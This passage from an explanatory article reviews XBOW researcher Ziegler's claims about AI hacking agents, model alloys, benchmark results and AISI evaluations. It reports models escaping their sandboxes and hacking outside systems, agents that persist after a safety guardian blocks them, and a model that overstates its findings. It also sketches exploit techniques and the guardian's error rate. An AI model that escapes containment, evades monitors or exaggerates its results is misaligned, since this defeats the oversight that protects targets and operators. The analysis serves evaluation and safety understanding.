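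This must be because both attempts tend to fail on the same tasks. For example, if the alloy could never solve a quarter of the tasks and had a 75% chance of solving each of the others, one attempt would solve 56% of all tasks and two together would solve 70%, which is close to what Ziegler found. Many more attempts would bring the total close to 75% but never past it.

### When alloys fail

The more the models differed, the more an alloy helped. Ziegler measured how similar two models were by the Spearman correlation between their success rates on individual tasks. It is 1 if both models rank the tasks in the same order of difficulty and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest correlation of the pairs he tried, at 0.46, and gained the most from being combined.

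Models from the same company were too alike for combining them to help. Alloys of Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0, or of Sonnet with Anthropic's smaller Haiku, performed like the average of their two parts. (Elsewhere in the post, Ziegler wrote that every alloy he tried beat its parts, which can't be right if these are included.) These results rule out the possibility that switching between models helps in itself.

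A much weaker model can make an alloy perform worse, and if the two models are unequal, the stronger one should get more of the calls. Ziegler also advised against alloys for tasks that need steady progress and for tasks that only one model does well. Alloys can also cost more, because model providers discount text they have recently processed, and an agent sends the same long conversation again and again. With an alloy, two providers each have to process and store that conversation.

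The team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software, tested the same method outside XBOW. Their agent picked a model at random at each step, and they tried five combinations of models on 50 bugs.

| Combination | Bugs fixed together | Bugs fixed by each model alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 | 39 | 32 and 33 |
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 32, 33 and 29 |
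| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 32 and 29 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 31 | 32 and 32 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 20 | 32 and 16 |

The only combination that did better than its best member alone was GPT-5 with Sonnet 4. A difference of one or two bugs out of 50 means nothing, but this result held up on the full benchmark of 500. There the team alternated the two models instead of choosing at random, and together they fixed 333 bugs, more than either did alone.

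The team's explanation was that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 were the only two models in close competition. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were level on these 50 bugs yet gained nothing from being combined, which fits Ziegler's finding about models from one company. At XBOW, Sonnet was clearly stronger than Gemini, yet their alloy gained a lot. Perhaps fixing a bug depends more on steady progress than finding a way into a website does, so a weaker model's occasional good ideas are worth less.

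A 2026 study by SRLabs, a security consultancy, supports the premise that models have different strengths. Different models found different classes of flaw, and together they found far more than any one model did. But SRLabs pooled the results of separate runs, so the study doesn't test whether models do better when they share a conversation.

### Does XBOW still use alloys?

The alloy of Sonnet and Gemini was only briefly XBOW's best engine. In August 2025, a month after Ziegler's post, he and de Moor reported that GPT-5 solved 79% of the internal benchmark, compared with 55% for the alloy.

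XBOW still uses the term "model alloy", but more broadly. In a section on why XBOW uses one, Ziegler and Knorps extend the term to cover sending each task to a suitable model and coordinating the agents. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle*, from the same month, likewise describes using different models to explore a target, craft exploits and validate them. For example, XBOW didn't use Opus 4.6 to log in to websites because it clicked the right small button in only 54.5% of Ziegler's test cases.

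In 2025 Ziegler described the use of different models for different tasks as an alternative to alloys, but rejected it for the solver because of the overhead. XBOW has since adopted it for the system as a whole. It is undocumented whether any solver still switches models mid-conversation.

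## What has he said about AI's hacking ability, and does the evidence support it?

Ziegler has used XBOW's results to argue that testing a language model on its own understates how well it can hack, that autonomous attacks are already possible, and that the newest models are a large advance but still need tools and checks around them. XBOW sells those tools and checks, so all three claims help its business. Much of the evidence comes from XBOW's internal benchmark, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave the company early access to several of the models he reviewed. Results from people without a commercial interest therefore deserve extra weight.

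### Does testing a model alone understate it?

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5 in August 2025 showed no progress in hacking over an earlier model, o3. The tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, and simulated attacks on whole networks, none of which GPT-5 could complete unaided. Soon afterwards, de Moor and Ziegler reported that the same model had greatly improved XBOW's results. It raised the success rate on the internal benchmark from the alloy's 55% to 79% and cut the median number of steps to a working exploit from 24 to 17.

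They saw a similar jump on real websites whose owners had invited testing, where the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. One run with GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws that the old set-up had found, while one run with the old set-up found only 23% of the flaws found with GPT-5.

De Moor and Ziegler gave much of the credit to XBOW's system, which used specially built tools, repeated attempts and a coordinator. OpenAI had written that its own results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", since a better surrounding system could improve them.

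But the rise from 55% to 79% shows only that GPT-5 was better than the alloy, not what the system contributed, because both scores come from the same system with different models in it. To measure the system's effect, XBOW would have to run GPT-5 in a simple agent on the same benchmark, and de Moor and Ziegler reported no such test. The closest evidence they gave was that o3, which had performed level with GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests, had been of little use to them. XBOW's system may have brought out a difference that didn't appear in OpenAI's tests, or searching websites may be a different skill from OpenAI's exercises.

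Better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests that use a simple agent and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The researchers say this setup keeps results comparable but understates what models can do. In their simulated network attacks they allow 100 million tokens, and models were still improving at that limit.

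XBOW's later work supports the same conclusion. In September 2026, Ziegler's results for Grok 4.7 looked mixed until he separated them by the software around the model. XBOW says that inside Build, a system from Grok's developer xAI, Grok 4.7 was much better than Grok 4.6. So the general claim is sound, though nobody has published a measurement of how much XBOW's own system adds.

### What counts as an autonomous attack?

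The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. It said that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks "but cannot yet execute them autonomously", and that no fully autonomous end-to-end attacks had been reported. It said this was because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

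Ziegler (2026) responded on 2 March in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*. He called the report excellent but disagreed with it on this point. He wrote that XBOW's agents had submitted over 1,060 vulnerabilities on HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their software, and had reached first place on its global leaderboard.

In one of his examples, which took 48 steps, the agent read a private file on a website's server. It had found a minor flaw that let it make the server send requests, but it couldn't see the replies. It then built image files that pointed to the private file. The server's image software converted the file's contents into the colours of a picture one pixel high, and the agent turned the colours back into text, byte by byte. In another example, a benchmark exercise, it decrypted a cookie in 17.5 minutes by exploiting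 differences in the site's error messages.

These cases count against the view that agents can't get through long sequences. But Ziegler himself pointed out that the two sides mean different things by an attack. The Safety Report uses the word for the whole operation of getting in, moving from machine to machine, staying there and stealing data. XBOW's agents work within limits agreed for a penetration test and stop once they have proved that a way in exists. So the 1,060 reports don't contradict the statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack.

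The 1,060 "attacks" in the essay's title are flaws that the agents found and XBOW submitted. Ziegler didn't say how many attempts it took to find them, which you would need to know to judge the agents' reliability, or how many reports the companies accepted. XBOW's leaderboard position does suggest that many were good.

Ziegler wrote that there was "No human in the loop for any of it", but further down he explained that humans reviewed the findings for compliance before submission. He said they took no part in finding or exploiting the flaws. If so, it's fair to call the hacking autonomous, but not the whole process from target to submitted report. He also promised "zero false positives", which is hard to reconcile with the admission seven months earlier that XBOW's validators had wrongly passed some findings.

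His weakest argument concerns the length of tasks. The Safety Report had said that agents could complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. Ziegler countered that XBOW's system had matched 40 hours of professional work in 28 minutes. But the professional solved about 88 separate exercises in those 40 hours, or about 27 minutes each, so the result agrees with the report's estimate.

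Stronger support for his view came a few weeks later from outside the company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test of a new Anthropic model on a simulated corporate network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten and also completed a second network, which the first version had failed to complete.

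AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. XBOW's agents had found a way in and stopped there, while AISI's models started with access to the network and took it over. Together, these results made a complete autonomous attack on a weakly defended company look feasible by spring 2026.

The statement about what had been reported is also out of date. By that summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others had escaped the sandboxes meant to contain them and hacked into outside systems, as described in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, which includes an interview with Ziegler.

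Criminals don't need fully autonomous AI. The Safety Report cites an intrusion, disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only for critical decisions. In TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group said the lack of full autonomy "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers already use AI to find flaws and write exploits.

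### How large was the advance in spring 2026?

Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reported that GPT-5 had missed 40% of the flaws in XBOW's benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had missed 18%, and OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Three weeks later, *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) added results for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had invited XBOW to assess before the model's announcement in April. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the website's source code.

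In the Mythos post he suggested comparing models by their odds of discovery, which are the hit rate divided by the miss rate. A model that finds 90% of flaws has odds of 90 to 10, or 9. Odds show differences near the top of the scale that percentages hide. The table converts his figures to odds and adds Grok 4.5, which he tested in July.

| Model | Flaws missed | Flaws found | Odds of discovery |
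|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 18% | 82% | 4.6 |
| Mythos Preview | about 10% | about 90% | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Grok 4.5 | about 7% | about 93% | 13 |

The Mythos figure comes from cutting Opus 4.6's 18% miss rate by 42%, which leaves 10.4% if both posts used the same test. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the hit rate rose by half, while the odds of a hit rose sixfold. But odds also magnify chance differences. At a 90% hit rate, two extra percentage points raise the odds from 9 to 11.5, and Ziegler didn't say how many flaws the benchmark contains. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is too big for chance to explain, but the order of the last three models could easily be luck.

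Scores from different years can't be compared, either. GPT-5 solved 79% of the internal benchmark in August 2025 but only 60% in April 2026. Either the benchmark or the way XBOW ran it must have changed, and the posts reporting the scores don't explain how.

AISI found a similar advance using its own tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. In February 2026 the institute had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos, which fits Ziegler's finding that the two were close. (They were also level on a range of other hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*.)

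### Do the new models still need help?

Ziegler called Mythos Preview "a brain without a body". It was excellent at reading code, and by the end of the first week XBOW's testers had used it to find several new flaws in open-source software. It was less good at proving that a flaw could be exploited, and it tended to rate its findings as more important in practice than they were.

Ziegler tested the value of the "body" by taking away either the source code or access to the running website. Losing the website lowered scores more, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. He concluded that a model needs a safe way to interact with the live site, which XBOW provides. But the scoring partly explains the result. A model passed only if it produced a validated exploit, so one that identified the right line of code but couldn't make an attack work scored nothing. The test shows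 that live access helps models exploit flaws, but it is weaker evidence that live access helps find them.

He also tested the models' judgement by asking them whether a script was safe to run against a customer's website. His team had labelled a large set of borderline cases by hand. Mythos Preview matched the labels 77.8% of the time, Opus 4.6 81.2%, and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 90.1%. XBOW had tuned its prompts for Haiku, so Ziegler considered Opus the fairer comparison. When he read Mythos's reasoning, he often found it reasonable, because some scripts broke the intent of the rules but not their wording. Part of the gap may therefore come from vague rules.

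AISI's results suggest that a model can now accomplish a lot with few tools. With only a simple agent and the 2.5 million token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest exercises, each of which would take a person eight hours or more, on every attempt. But a model that retrieves the hidden text in such an exercise has clearly succeeded, and a company's website offers no such check. Ziegler's case for validation is therefore stronger than his case for elaborate tools.

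Mythos was also expensive. Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model. Ziegler found Mythos the most precise model for a given number of tokens, but for the same money it was often better to run GPT-5.5 for longer. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* wrongly reports that GPT-5.5 was ahead on a fixed token budget. It also calls XBOW's tests independent, which is true only in that XBOW isn't part of Anthropic.

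### Cheaper models and attackers

Since then, cost has become Ziegler's main theme. In his July test of Grok 4.5 for XBOW, the model solved about 75% of the benchmark for around a dollar, compared with about 65% for its nearest rivals. GPT-5.5 did slightly better only at much higher budgets. Kassianik (2026) also argues in *Beyond Success Rate* that benchmarks for security agents should measure economic efficiency as well as success.

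In XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models*, Ziegler applied the argument to attackers, who "do not usually need the best model in the world". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expensive model breaks into 80% of websites at $10 a try and a cheap one into 20% at $1. With $100, an attacker can try the expensive model on ten sites and expect eight break-ins, or try the cheap one on a hundred sites and expect twenty. A defender has a particular site to protect and wants to find every flaw in it, so the calculation is different.

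His main example was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It performed like a strong closed model from several months before. He wrote that it would have been "the next Mythos" if it had come out six months earlier, and that open-weight models could reach Mythos's level in about six months, around the start of 2027.

Ziegler's estimate of the gap is reasonable, since AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading models, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM level with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. The results may differ because Ziegler's benchmark also requires a working exploit.

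He told CyberScoop that a cheap model could now overtake an expensive one by running for longer. Half a year earlier, he said, an open model given a long and complex task "would just get lost", so extra time didn't help it.

### Safety and policy

Ziegler's remarks on safety are mostly about engineering. Ziegler and Knorps wrote that language models can have great ideas "but are never to be trusted". XBOW therefore has a separate guardian vet commands, using both fixed rules and a model. If the guardian blocks a command, the agent has to find another plan, and XBOW stops agents that persist instead. Grok 4.5 was blocked at least as often as several other models, but XBOW almost never had to stop it.

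The system's safety depends on how good the guardian is. If its model is Haiku 4.5, as the specially tuned prompts suggest, it probably misjudges about one in ten borderline commands, although some of those mistakes will be blocking harmless scripts. In the March essay, Ziegler also endorsed the Safety Report's call for emergency stop mechanisms, but said they had to be automatic because people would react too slowly.

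He has said much less about what governments should do. CyberScoop paraphrased him as saying that the 2026 sandbox escapes should alarm lawmakers. In the post on affordable models, he wrote that if only the best model could do useful hacking, the problem would be "serious but relatively contained", and access and governance would matter a lot. Cheap, capable models make the problem broader. This implies that restricting a few top models can't be enough, but he didn't say that such restrictions are wrong. In another model comparison for XBOW in November 2026, he and his colleague Steve Buckley again discussed how costs affect efforts to restrict access.

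His colleagues De Moor and Waisman have been blunter, arguing on XBOW's blog that limiting Mythos to selected organisations shuts out small businesses and hospitals, while attackers soon get the same capability elsewhere. Waisman also wrote the company's post about OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face. Ziegler is not an author of either post, and there is no record of him backing a particular law or taking a position on whether developers should release model weights.
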